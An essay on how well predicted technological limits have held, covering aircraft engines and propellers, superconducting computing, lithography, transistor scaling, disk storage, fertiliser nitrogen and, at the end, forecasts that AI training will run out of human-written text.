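Sanford Moss's gas turbines had burned far too much fuel to compete with piston engines, but he found a better use for the turbine in the turbocharger. In 1918 he took an American Liberty engine to the top of Pikes Peak in Colorado, about 14,000 feet up. The engine had produced about 350 horsepower near sea level. At the summit it produced about 230 on its own and 356 with the turbocharger.

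The Rolls-Royce Merlin, which powered the Spitfire fighter, had a gear-driven supercharger. Early versions had a single compressor wheel and gave about 1,030 horsepower at 16,000 feet. The Merlin 61 of 1942 had two wheels in series. If each wheel multiplies the air pressure by 2.25, together they multiply it by about five, enough to feed the cylinders at twice sea-level pressure at 23,500 feet.

A compressor that is 70% efficient needs about 270 horsepower for every kilogram of air per second to raise the pressure of air at −32°C fivefold, and it heats the air to about 170°C. Hot air is less dense and can make the fuel detonate too early, so Rolls-Royce added a cooler between the supercharger and the cylinders.

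The Merlin 61 gave about 1,390 horsepower at 23,500 feet. That was 35% more than the early engine gave at 16,000 feet, from cylinders of the same size and in air 22% thinner. Part of the gain came from better fuel, which could withstand higher pressures without detonating. At 30,000 feet, a Spitfire with the new engine was about 70 mph faster than one with the single-stage Merlin 45.

Superchargers therefore solved much of the problem of running piston engines in thin air, at least up to the heights where wartime aircraft fought. They fell far short of the 69,000 feet Whittle had in mind, where air would have to be compressed 21-fold just to restore sea-level pressure.

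Work on turbochargers and superchargers kept the piston engine competitive, but it also trained people who could build its replacement. A turbocharger has a compressor and a turbine on one shaft, so a firm that made turbochargers already knew a good deal about the main parts of a jet engine. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites General Electric's long experience with them as one reason it was ahead of its American rival Pratt & Whitney, which spent the war building piston engines. At Rolls-Royce, Stanley Hooker led the work on the Merlin's supercharger and then on the company's early jets.

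### Turbocompound engines

A piston engine typically loses more than a third of its fuel's energy in the exhaust. A turbocompound engine recovers some of it with turbines that help turn the crankshaft. The Wright R-3350 Turbo-Compound, an American 18-cylinder engine, had three turbines, each driven by the exhaust from six cylinders. Fluid couplings connected the turbines to the crankshaft and protected them from its vibration. At take-off the turbines contributed about 500 of the engine's 3,400 horsepower.

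In cruising flight the engine burned as little as 0.38 pounds of fuel per horsepower-hour. For fuels like petrol, the share of the energy that an engine turns into shaft power is roughly

efficiency = 0.136 / (pounds of fuel per horsepower-hour)

so the Turbo-Compound reached about 36%, compared with 27% for the ordinary engine that Buckingham had assumed in 1922. The British Napier Nomad did even better. It combined a 12-cylinder diesel engine with a compressor and turbine much like those of a jet. The turbine drove the compressor, and variable gearing passed any surplus power to the crankshaft. The second version gave about 3,100 horsepower and burned 0.345 pounds per horsepower-hour, an efficiency of about 39%.

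These were impressive gains in economy, but they did little for speed. The Turbo-Compound's turbines added 17% to its power, which by the cube law would make an aircraft only about 5% faster. Both engines still weighed a little over a pound per horsepower, about the same as good engines around 1940. Airlines gained range instead. The Douglas DC-7C, which entered service in 1956 with four Turbo-Compounds, could usually cross the North Atlantic nonstop in either direction.

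The devices made the engines more complex. Wright called them power recovery turbines, or PRTs, and mechanics joked that the letters stood for "parts recovery turbine". The Nomad never entered service. The British government stopped paying for it in 1955, and by then gas turbines could drive a propeller with far fewer moving parts.

### Turboprops

The turboprop replaced the piston engine with a gas turbine but kept the propeller. Its turbine extracts nearly all the useful energy from the hot gas. Some of this power drives the compressor, and the rest drives the propeller through a gearbox, which turns it at a much lower speed than the turbine. In the Rolls-Royce Dart, the turbine turned about ten times as fast as the propeller. The Dart's compressor had two wheels in series, like the supercharger of the later Merlin engines.

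Four Darts powered the Vickers Viscount, which in July 1950 became the first turbine-powered airliner to carry paying passengers, almost two years before the Comet. Regular services began in 1953, and Vickers built more than 440 Viscounts. The plane cruised at a little over 300 mph, no faster than the best piston airliners, and its engines burned more fuel per horsepower than a Turbo-Compound. But they were much lighter and ran on cheap kerosene. Passengers liked the Viscount because it hardly shook, the quality von Ohain had wanted in 1933.

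Turboprops have lasted on short routes because a jet's extra speed saves little time there. A regional turboprop cruising at 320 mph covers 250 miles in 47 minutes, and a jet at 500 mph is only 17 minutes faster. Over 3,000 miles, the jet saves almost three and a half hours. Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, report that by the 1960s turboprops completely dominated the market for aircraft with fewer than 50 seats and held about half the market for those with 51 to 90. The oil crisis of the 1970s and the growth of short connecting flights in the United States then increased demand for them. The European manufacturer ATR still builds turboprop airliners.

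All of this is consistent with propeller theory, which predicted trouble only at high speeds. The hardest case for the theory is the Tupolev Tu-95, a Soviet bomber of the 1950s that cruises at Mach 0.75, according to Spinardi and Slayton. Each of its four turboprops produces almost 15,000 horsepower and turns two propellers, one behind the other, in opposite directions. The rear propeller recovers energy from the swirl that the front one leaves in the air.

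The propellers are 5.6 metres across but turn at only about 750 revolutions per minute, so their tips rotate at 220 metres per second. When the aircraft cruises at Mach 0.75 and 36,000 feet, the tips move through the air at about Mach 1.06, and the outer part of every blade is supersonic. This must reduce efficiency somewhat, but the aircraft can still fly very long distances at speeds close to those of jet bombers.

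The Tu-95 also helps distinguish the propeller's limits from the piston engine's. Its engines weigh less than half a pound per horsepower. Piston engines of the same total power, at a pound per horsepower, would have made the aircraft more than 30,000 pounds heavier, and no production piston engine delivered much more than a quarter of the power of one of its turboprops. The gas turbine made a fast propeller aircraft possible by supplying enough power to cover the propeller's losses.

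The Tu-95 and the airliner based on it had drawbacks that a bomber crew could put up with more easily than an airline could. Spinardi and Slayton write that both aircraft were reportedly very noisy, and that their complicated gearboxes needed a lot of maintenance.

### When jets became cheaper

The first jet airliner was far more expensive to run than the piston aircraft it competed with. Rosenberg and colleagues compare direct operating costs, which include fuel, crew and maintenance, per available seat for each mile flown. The table gives their figures in 1954 cents, with the hourly cost they imply.

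| Airliner | Year | Cost per seat-mile (cents) | Seat-miles per hour | Implied cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Havilland Comet | 1952 | 4.23 | 21,500 | $910 |
| Lockheed Super Constellation (piston) | 1953 | about 1.9 | 25,000 | $475 |
| Boeing 707 | 1959 | 1.72 | 73,000 | $1,260 |

The Comet was much faster than the Super Constellation, but it had only about half as many seats, so it produced fewer seat-miles per hour at almost twice the cost. Airlines could fill it because passengers would pay for speed and comfort. Fatal accidents took it out of service in 1954. By the time the 707 appeared, the Comet's costs had fallen only to the level of the DC-7C's.

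The 707 cost more than two and a half times as much per hour to fly as the Super Constellation, but in that time it produced almost three times as many seat-miles, because it was both faster and larger. High speed spreads many costs over more miles, since crews are paid by the hour and an aircraft that finishes a flight sooner can start another.

Jets became cheaper in about 1958 and 1959 on nonstop flights across the United States and the North Atlantic. Long routes suited them best because a jet burns a lot of fuel while climbing and saves time mainly at cruising height. Rosenberg and colleagues give average costs for each type of aircraft, which are not enough to work out how long a route had to be for a jet to be cheaper. Smaller jets such as the Boeing 727 and Douglas DC-9 took over many medium and short routes during the 1960s.

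The jet's initial cost advantage was small. Its lowest figure for 1959, 1.56 cents, was about 18% below the cost of the best piston airliners, and at 1.72 cents the saving was about 9%. The cost of four-engine piston airliners had fallen by over 4% a year between 1940 and 1953, so two to five more years at that rate would have closed the gap.

But the 707's costs fell faster, to about one cent by 1964, partly because airlines learned how to maintain the engines. They had begun with overhaul schedules based on piston engines, and could extend them only 200 hours at a time, after testing. Jets proved much more reliable than those schedules implied. Maintenance costs for one widely used Pratt & Whitney engine typically fell to about 30% of their initial level over a decade. An airline could hardly have predicted this from the cost of running a Comet, or from aerodynamics.

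### Turbofans and open fans

Engineers made the jet more like a propeller by developing the turbofan. A turbofan's bypass ratio is the amount of air the fan sends around the core divided by the amount that goes through the core.

A fan increases thrust for the same fuel by spreading the engine's energy over more air. At a flight speed of 250 metres per second (560 mph), a turbojet with an exhaust speed of 600 metres per second has a propulsive efficiency of 59%. If a fan spreads the same energy over six times as much air (a bypass ratio of five), the air leaves at about 335 metres per second, ignoring losses in the fan and its turbine. Propulsive efficiency rises to 86%, and the engine produces 45% more thrust for the same fuel. A duct around the fan slows the incoming air before it meets the blades, so the fan works well at speeds where an ordinary propeller would lose efficiency.

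Sceptics expected the drag from a turbofan's greater width to cancel its fuel saving. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Pratt & Whitney cut the fuel consumption of the B-52 bomber's engines by 19% by converting a turbojet into a turbofan. Early studies put the best bypass ratio at only about 1.5. Cliff Simpson, an engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, disagreed and ran a small test that showed a ratio of 12 could work. Engines with high bypass ratios burned up to 30% less fuel than those with low ones and made wide-body airliners such as the Boeing 747 practical.

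In *Discontinuities, Convergence and Survival of Inefficient Trajectories in Technical Progress* (2001), Bonaccorsi, Giuri and Pierotti scored 114 jet engines on a scale where the best engines get 1. The engines of the 1950s scored about 0.2, the first successful families of turbofans 0.4 to 0.5, and the first with high bypass ratios about 0.7. The scores combine fuel consumption, compression, thrust-to-weight ratio and bypass ratio. Because a high bypass ratio directly raises an engine's score, the scores somewhat exaggerate the fan's contribution, but the large falls in fuel consumption are real.

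Moving more air improves efficiency, and removing the duct should allow an even larger fan without the duct's weight and drag. The propfan applied this idea, using a propeller with thin, swept blades for flight at about Mach 0.8. Sweep delays shock waves on a blade much as it does on a wing. Engineers had suggested propfans in the 1950s, but according to Spinardi and Slayton, the materials were too weak and fuel was too cheap.

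After the oil crisis of 1973, the price of aviation fuel in the United States rose from 12 cents a gallon to more than a dollar. NASA began to study propfans, and estimates of the fuel they might save ranged from 30% to 50%. A scale model was highly efficient at Mach 0.8. General Electric flew a full-size version, the unducted fan, on a Boeing 727 in August 1986, and Boeing planned an airliner around it.

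No airline ordered a propfan. The noise was manageable but higher than anyone wanted, and nobody knew what maintenance would cost. Oil had also fallen from about $37 a barrel in 1980 to about $15 in 1988, while ordinary turbofans kept improving. General Electric already had a share in a turbofan that was selling very well, and Brian Rowe, who ran its engine business, later recalled thinking that the unducted fan would only be "killing our own business". Tests had supported the propfan's aerodynamics, but it failed because the saving was too small to justify the expense and risk of a new aircraft.

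CFM International, a joint venture of General Electric's successor GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, is trying again with an "open fan". The unducted fan of the 1980s had two rotors turning in opposite directions, while the new engine has one rotor with a row of stationary blades behind it to straighten the flow. CFM International's *Open Fan advances toward flight test demonstration* (2026) gives a target of burning over 20% less fuel than engines now in service, while flying at the same speeds and altitudes as today's turbofans.

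The programme is still some way from producing an engine that airlines can buy. By July 2026 its engineers had completed preliminary design reviews of the fan blades, the stationary blades and the core, and Aviation Week's *CFM's Open Fan Passes Preliminary Design Review Milestone* reports that the company was beginning to make parts for its first ground demonstrator. In 2022 GE expected to start ground tests of a complete engine around the middle of the decade, but the company now aims to run it before the decade ends. AirInsight reports that flight tests on an Airbus A380 will not take place until 2029. Another AirInsight article explains that the engine for those flights will use the core of an existing business-jet engine because the new core is still being designed. The flights can therefore test the fan at high speed, but not the full saving in fuel.

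Airbus is seriously considering the open fan for the successor to its A320neo, but it would prefer to give airlines a choice of engines. Only one manufacturer is developing an open fan, according to AIN's *Assessing Airbus' Engine Options for Next-Gen Narrowbody Airliner* (2026). The large fan needs a different wing to clear the ground, so offering a conventional engine as well would practically mean designing two wings. Boeing has been more doubtful about how much fuel the open fan would save once installed on an aircraft.

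### How the prediction turned out

Messerschmitt's 1938 letter to the German Air Ministry, with its complaints about engine weight, propellers and wings, is a convenient version to score.

He was right about fighters. By the early 1950s the major air forces had stopped ordering fighters with piston engines. The speed record for piston aircraft was 469 mph in 1939. Enthusiasts worked for decades with modified racers, and by 2017 they had raised it to only about 531 mph, close to the 525 mph that Stack had calculated before the war.

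The claim about engine weight has held up best. Piston engines became more economical and worked much better at altitude, but their weight per horsepower barely changed after 1940. Rosenberg and colleagues add that near the speed of sound a jet is more efficient overall than a piston engine and propeller, even if compressibility doesn't reduce the propeller's efficiency. The case against piston engines in very fast flight was therefore sound, even though part of the argument about propellers was weak.

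The prediction was wrong if it meant that propellers would disappear. Better blades and more powerful engines raised the propeller's speed limit, and most airlines stopped trying to fly faster. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, shows that the cruising speed of airliners rose sharply with the first jets and then stayed about the same. That speed, around Mach 0.8, is too fast for an ordinary propeller but perhaps not for an open fan. Engineers would not be designing open fans if most passengers now flew at Mach 2.

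In 1930, the evidence for losses at propeller tips was much stronger than the evidence for a limit on the weight of piston engines. Yet designers found ways to reduce or tolerate the tip losses, while engine weight proved much harder to reduce. Good evidence that an effect was real was a poor guide to how easily engineers could work around it.

The prediction was also of little use for timing. An airline that accepted it in 1930, when Whittle applied for his patent, would have waited 22 years for a jet airliner and about 28 for one cheaper to run than its piston-engined rivals. Meanwhile, the cost of a seat-mile on the best piston airliners fell by about three-quarters between the Boeing 247 of 1933 and the Super Constellation of 1953.

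## How often predicted limits have held in other technologies

The people who predicted the propeller's failure were right about fighters but too pessimistic about propellers in general, and their predictions gave little guidance on timing. One case can't show whether that record is typical. In the fullest study to apply Constant's concept to another technology, De Liso and colleagues examined IBM's attempt between 1964 and 1983 to build a superconducting computer.

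### IBM's superconducting computer

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough. For the metals IBM used, that means within about ten degrees of absolute zero. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge, calculated that electrons would cross a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors in pairs, with no voltage to push them. A magnetic field or too much current stops this flow, and a voltage of a few thousandths of a volt appears. The device, now called a Josephson junction, can therefore work as a switch. In 1966 Juri Matisoo of IBM showed that a junction could switch in less than a billionth of a second (Mody 2016, *Between research and development*).

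An electrical signal in a computer travels roughly 15 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a machine that completes a step every two or three nanoseconds has to fit its processor and memory into a very small space, and all its heat has to be removed from that space. In 1980 Wilhelm Anacker, who led the project, estimated that a mainframe carrying out 250 million instructions a second would give off about 20 kilowatts with the best semiconductors of the time and less than 10 watts with Josephson junctions. The saving in electricity would have been much smaller, because a refrigerator needs very roughly a kilowatt to remove one watt of heat at the low temperatures the junctions require. The main advantage was that engineers could have packed the circuits tightly without overheating them.

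IBM's researchers expected a superconducting computer to be at least 10 times faster than a semiconductor one, and thought 100 times was conceivable. Some physicists warned in the 1970s that semiconductors were nearing a plateau. Matisoo told Physics Today in 1978 that he hoped for a 10- to 50-fold gain over IBM's fastest machine, and Anacker added that heat would make it harder for semiconductor computers to keep improving. The researchers had also expected superconducting circuits to be cheap. According to De Liso and colleagues, nobody in the 1960s could have predicted that a transistor would cost 0.4 cents by the mid-1970s.

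By 1980 IBM's managers wanted a formal comparison of Josephson and silicon chips. A team under the physicist Emerson Pugh estimated how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years, and concluded that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. Later that year, 12 of the 15 members of a review group voted to stop the project. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought it had been so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault. He took it over on condition that he had two years to find out. At its peak the project employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. The National Security Agency, which wanted faster machines for breaking codes, paid about a quarter of that.

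*Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) reports that the engineers ran a small prototype at 3.7 nanoseconds per step and built a production line that could make junctions precisely enough for computer chips, which critics had long said was impossible. But they never designed a reliable fast memory. Their switches also sometimes failed to reset between steps, which made it hard to see how a practical machine could get below about one nanosecond per step. By 1983 they expected only about a threefold advantage over silicon when the computer came out, and less after that. IBM ended the project on 23 September. Logue later wrote that his 125 people could not compete with the thousands improving silicon around the world. The Japanese government funded a similar programme from 1981 to 1989, which ended the same way.

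Silicon improved more than expected, and the superconducting computer turned out to have limits of its own, both of which weakened the case for the project. Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist, wrote in 1985 that such restrictions "must be discovered by expensive experience". This probably biases many comparisons between an old technology and a new one in favor of the new one, because thousands of engineers already know the old technology's faults from daily work, while most of the new one's faults are still unknown.

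Anacker was partly right about heat. IBM's mainframes used bipolar transistors, and Gallagher and colleagues report that rising heat forced bipolar chips out of high-performance computers about a decade after the project ended. But IBM replaced them with another kind of silicon transistor, the MOSFET, in circuits that use very little power when not switching.

De Liso and colleagues call the superconducting computer a "false-failed innovation", a technology that people examine and discard but that later succeeds under other conditions. Their main evidence is the company D-Wave, which began selling computers with Josephson junctions in the 2010s. IBM and Google have since built quantum computers with these junctions too. But these machines use the junctions for a different purpose, so they don't confirm the prediction that superconductors would overtake silicon in ordinary computing.

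### Optical lithography

To print a circuit on a chip, manufacturers shine light through a template, called a mask, onto a wafer of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The finer the pattern, the smaller and faster the transistors. From 1977 onwards, experts in the industry confidently predicted the end of this method, and Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs their reasoning. It starts from a standard formula in optics:

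smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens, the coating and the manufacturing process. The experts took k to be about 1 and thought that NA could not go much above 0.167. They also expected trouble with wavelengths shorter than about 240 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Those figures give a smallest feature of about 1.4 microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, and the experts expected one or the other to take over before the end of the 1980s.

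The limit on the lens looks like a fact of optics, but it came partly from what chip makers wanted. A larger lens keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Chip makers wanted the depth of focus to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature, to leave some margin for error in focusing. With k equal to 1, the depth divided by the feature size is 0.5/NA, whatever the wavelength. This ratio is at least 3 only if NA is at most 0.167.

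During the 1980s chip makers learned to work with a ratio of about 1, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Nikon and Canon found ways to make much larger lenses. Better coatings and tighter process control reduced k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With both NA and k at 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 microns at the same wavelength, a sixth of the supposed limit. Henderson concludes that the experts had mistaken current performance for an absolute limit. Meanwhile, IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

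By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns, and they expected chipmakers to stop using optical lithography for the most advanced chips within three or four years. They were wrong again. Engineers later used laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised NA to 1.35. With k at 0.25, the lowest possible value for a single exposure, the formula gives a limit of 0.036 microns, a fortieth of the one experts calculated in the late 1970s.

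Manufacturers began mass production with a successor, extreme ultraviolet light, in about 2019, roughly 30 years later than experts had predicted. Its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, and its developers originally called it soft X-rays, so it resembles the radiation that the experts expected. But the X-ray machines of the 1980s cast a full-size shadow of the mask, while the new ones use mirrors to project a reduced image.

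### The end of voltage scaling

For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches each second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by the same factor. If they halve everything, C halves, V² falls to a quarter and f can double, so each transistor uses a quarter of the power. Four times as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per unit of area stays the same.

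This works only as long as the voltage keeps falling. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, which has to come down along with the supply voltage. A little current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows tenfold each time designers lower the threshold by a certain step. At room temperature the step is at least 60 millivolts, and in practice it is often nearer 100. With a step of 100 millivolts, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies the leakage by 100. A transistor with a smaller step would switch off more sharply and could run at a lower voltage. But the minimum of 60 millivolts comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, so purer silicon or a finer pattern would not change it. Dennard's paper noted that this part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale, but it mattered little while chips ran at several volts.

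In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that if trends continued, processors would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. In 2004 Intel cancelled the planned successor to its Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several slower processors side by side. Voltages had levelled off at around one volt. If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions but keep the voltage and switching rate the same, each transistor uses half the power, but four times as many fit into the same area, so the heat per unit of area doubles. Raising the switching rate would add still more heat, so engineers could no longer raise it as quickly as before. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose more than a hundredfold between 1989 and 2004, but has less than doubled since.

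Gelsinger's prediction did best of those considered here. The limit applied to every transistor that switches in this way, and it arrived about when he expected. Even so, manufacturers kept using silicon. They continued to put more transistors on each chip, and programmers learned to divide work among several processors.

### Hard disks

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of a few hundred magnetic grains. Manufacturers can fit in more bits by making the grains smaller, but if a grain is too small, ordinary heat can reverse its magnetisation and erase the data. Engineers call this the superparamagnetic limit. On average, a grain keeps its direction for about

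time = t₀ × exp(KV/kT)

where t₀ is roughly a nanosecond, K the magnetic energy per unit of volume, V the volume of the grain and kT the thermal energy. If KV is 40 times kT, the grain lasts about seven years. Halve its volume, and it lasts half a second. Grains vary in size, so designers need a margin, and Semiconductor Digest gives the minimum ratio as about 55.

Charap, Lu and He (1997) used simulations to estimate that disks could store at most about 36 gigabits per square inch with longitudinal recording, the method then in use, in which the magnetisation lies flat along the disk. The industry had good reason to be sceptical, because earlier predictions had been far too low. Thompson and Best, in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), describe three earlier predictions of the maximum density, at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, as "dismal failures". The best disks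 in 2000 stored nearly a hundred times as much per square inch as the highest of the three.

Thompson and Best, who worked at IBM, nevertheless took the new limit more seriously because it was based on thermodynamics rather than on engineering difficulties like the earlier ones. They expected problems to start at about 40 gigabits per square inch. They also listed ways to reach 100 to 200: materials that are harder to magnetise, bits of a different shape, and better error correction.

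That forecast was quite accurate. White reported in 2001 that laboratories had already passed 50 gigabits per square inch. Products later did so too, still with longitudinal recording, according to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond*. In 2006 Scientific American reported that the long-predicted limit had arrived. Manufacturers were by then switching to perpendicular recording, in which the magnetisation points into the disk. The grains can be deeper, so they keep their volume while taking up less of the surface. Thompson and Best had listed this among the more extreme measures and thought it might allow two to four times the density. They remarked that its enthusiasts had so far spent "millions of dollars and billions of yen" and produced mainly dissertations and papers.

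Perpendicular recording soon had a predicted limit too, which a later article in Semiconductor Digest put at 500 to 1,000 gigabits per square inch. Manufacturers have since turned to disks that use a laser to heat each spot briefly while writing to it. The heat allows them to use a material with a much higher K, which a recording head could not magnetise cold. The Computer History Museum's *2023* dates these drives, with capacities of more than 30 terabytes, to that year. The formula for how long a grain lasts has held throughout, and engineers increased density by changing K and the shape of the grains.

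### Nitrogen for wheat

A much older prediction, about a resource running short, is the closest in form to the forecast that AI developers will run out of human text. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in *Address of the President before the British Association* that the world's wheat eaters faced a shortage. He counted 516.5 million of them, fed by 163 million acres yielding an average of 12.7 bushels an acre. He estimated that even if every wheat-growing country expanded its fields as far as it could, the extra 100 million acres would keep up with population growth only until 1931.

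After that, farmers would have to raise the average yield to about 20 bushels an acre. Wheat needs nitrogen, but plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. The only large source of usable ("fixed") nitrogen was sodium nitrate from the deserts of Chile. Crookes calculated that the higher yield would take an extra 12 million tons of nitrate a year, about ten times what Chile exported. On a generous estimate, the deposits would last 50 years at a million tons a year, but only about four at the rate wheat would require.

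Crookes also named the technology that would solve the problem. An electric arc can combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and he estimated that with cheap power from Niagara Falls, nitrate made this way would cost £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate. The address therefore predicted a failure and identified a rival technology that was still only a proposal.

Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, reports that Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde developed a working arc process in Norway in 1903 and that full commercial production began in 1907. *1900 On the brink of famine*, a history by Hydro, the Norwegian company that grew out of this work, links the founders' efforts directly to Crookes's appeal. The German chemical company BASF had also backed arcs, but it withdrew in 1911 in favour of Fritz Haber's method,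 which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. Haber's method took much less energy than the arc and still supplies most of the world's nitrogen fertiliser.

The shortage never came. In 1931 the world had a glut of wheat, and prices had collapsed. Farmers in the main exporting countries still used hardly any nitrogen fertiliser, but they had ploughed much more land. Crookes had played down the prospects of the Canadian prairies, which had about 1.3 million acres of wheat at the time of his warning and around 25 million by 1931. The warning may have helped prevent a later shortage by spurring chemists to act, since mined nitrate and manure could not feed today's population. Chile did not run out of nitrate either. Travis reports that estimates of how long its reserves would last had ranged from two decades to more than a century, and companies still mine the deposits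 today.

### How the five predictions score

The table scores each prediction on four questions.

| Prediction | Was the limit real? | Did it bind when predicted? | Did it bind the whole class? | Did the expected successor win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat will stop silicon mainframes from getting faster (1970s) | Yes, for bipolar chips | No, about a decade late | No, MOSFETs avoided it | No |
| Optical lithography will stop at 1.4 microns (late 1970s) | No, though the formula was right | No | No | No; a relative arrived about 30 years late |
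| Heat will end the rise in processor speed (2001) | Yes | Yes | Yes for speed, no for the number of transistors | No rival was expected to replace silicon |
| Disks will stop at 36 to 40 gigabits per square inch (1997–2000) | Yes | Roughly, but at a higher density | Longitudinal recording yes, all disks no | Yes, perpendicular recording, which engineers had thought possible but not certain |
| Wheat will run short after 1931 for lack of land and nitrogen (1898) | In the long run | No | No | Partly: synthetic nitrogen, but not from arcs |

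Most of the limits were real in some form, but only two predictions were close on timing. Perpendicular recording is the only proposed successor that clearly succeeded, and it was a new way of writing to the same kind of disk. No radically different technology displaced the old one on schedule in any of the five cases.

Whether a predicted limit held depends heavily on how broadly one defines the technology. The predicted disk limit held for longitudinal recording but not for hard disks as a whole. The predicted heat limit likewise held for bipolar transistors but not for silicon as a whole. An investor in a rival technology usually needs the limit to hold for the broader category, since a variant of the old technology can take the market just as easily as the rival can.

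A basis in physics did not guarantee a good prediction either. The formula for lithography was as sound as the one for transistor leakage, but people put less firmly fixed numbers into it. The 60 millivolts for leakage depends on running computers at room temperature, which few users would give up, while the 0.167 for lenses depended on chip makers' habits and the machines they owned. Before trusting a predicted limit, it is therefore worth asking what fixes each number in the calculation and who would gain from changing it.

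### Why a count of famous cases misleads

These five cases can't give a success rate, because nobody picked them at random. De Liso and colleagues point out that scholars tend to study clear successes and only occasionally failures. There is also some bias the other way, since a badly wrong forecast like Crookes's makes a good story, and Henderson studied lithography because it had outlived so many forecasts.

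Henderson shows how much the outcome affects the way people judge a prediction. If X-rays had replaced light in lithography on schedule, people could have explained it afterwards as a design reaching its limit, as the optical formula predicted. The calculation would now look like foresight, even though it would have been no better.

Repeated warnings make the problem worse. Suppose experts announce at the start of every year that a technology will reach its limit within five years, and it reaches that limit at the end of the thirtieth year. Only the last five of their 30 predictions were right. A historian who looks back a few years from when the limit was reached will find only correct predictions.

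To learn how much a warning tells us, we need to know how often such warnings appear when no change follows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a technology has a 10% chance of losing its dominant position in any given five-year period. Suppose also that experts warn of a limit before 80% of the periods in which this happens, and before 50% of the periods in which it does not. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a change after a warning is

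(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.08 / 0.53 ≈ 15%

Out of 1,000 such periods, 100 include a change, and 80 of those changes follow a warning. The other 900 periods include 450 warnings, so only 80 of the 530 warnings come before a change. A warning therefore raises the probability of a change from 10% to about 15%, even though warnings precede 80% of changes.

A historian who studies only technological revolutions can estimate the share that were preceded by warnings (80%), but not the share of quiet periods that also had warnings (50%). The probability of a revolution after a warning depends heavily on that second figure. If warnings appeared in only 10% of the quiet periods, the probability would be 47%.

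Warnings can be made more informative by counting only strong ones, such as those that rest on a well-tested theory, cover the whole class of designs and come with a plausible rival. Suppose such warnings precede 40% of changes but appear in only 5% of quiet periods. The probability of a change after a strong warning would again be about 47%, but 60% of changes would come without one. Nobody has collected the data to show whether real warnings follow this pattern.

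Even a weak warning can justify some research. A project with a 10% chance of success breaks even on average if success is worth ten times its cost. At 15%, about 6.7 times is enough. IBM, the most profitable company in the United States in 1983, could easily afford to spend $20 million a year at those odds, but they would have been a very poor reason to stop improving silicon.

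## Running out of text as a predicted limit for deep learning

Crookes's warning about nitrogen has a close modern counterpart. In June 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, predicted that if trends continued, sometime between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training language models on practically all the usable text people have made public (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*).

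Like Crookes's prediction, the prediction that deep learning will run out of text is based on comparing a stock with a growing demand. But training doesn't use text up. Every developer can train on the same web page, and can do so again next year, so the relevant demand is the amount of text in the largest single training run, not the total across all runs.

### How much text there is

Epoch AI put the stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so 300 trillion tokens is about 240 trillion words. This is an "effective" stock, which means the researchers left out text too poor to train on and counted the rest more than once, because a model can learn from the same text several times. They multiplied by two to five to allow for this repetition, which implies between 60 and 150 trillion tokens of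 distinct text.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues had made a very different estimate two years earlier, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They first estimated all the text in existence, whatever its quality, in five ways. For one, they assumed that each internet user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year and added up the years, which gave about 2,000 trillion words. The lowest estimate, about 100 trillion, was based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The highest, about 146,000 trillion, covered recorded speech. They thought a single rich company could probably obtain about 100 trillion words. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, phone calls and video meetings.

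Developers preferred higher-quality text, so the researchers also estimated how much of it existed, starting with books, scientific papers and computer code. Up to 170 million papers at 6,000 words each, for example, come to about a trillion words. Such sources made up 30% to 50% of a typical high-quality dataset, and selected web pages supplied much of the rest. Scaling up their total to include the rest gave 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. The researchers forecast in 2022 that datasets would reach this size in about 2024, and almost certainly before 2027.

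Epoch AI gives two reasons for the revision. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues found in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections of books and papers. Web pages are far more plentiful, so this raised the estimate about fivefold. In the same year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can train on the same dataset several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes raise a starting figure of roughly 10 trillion tokens to 100 to 250 trillion, not far from the new estimate.

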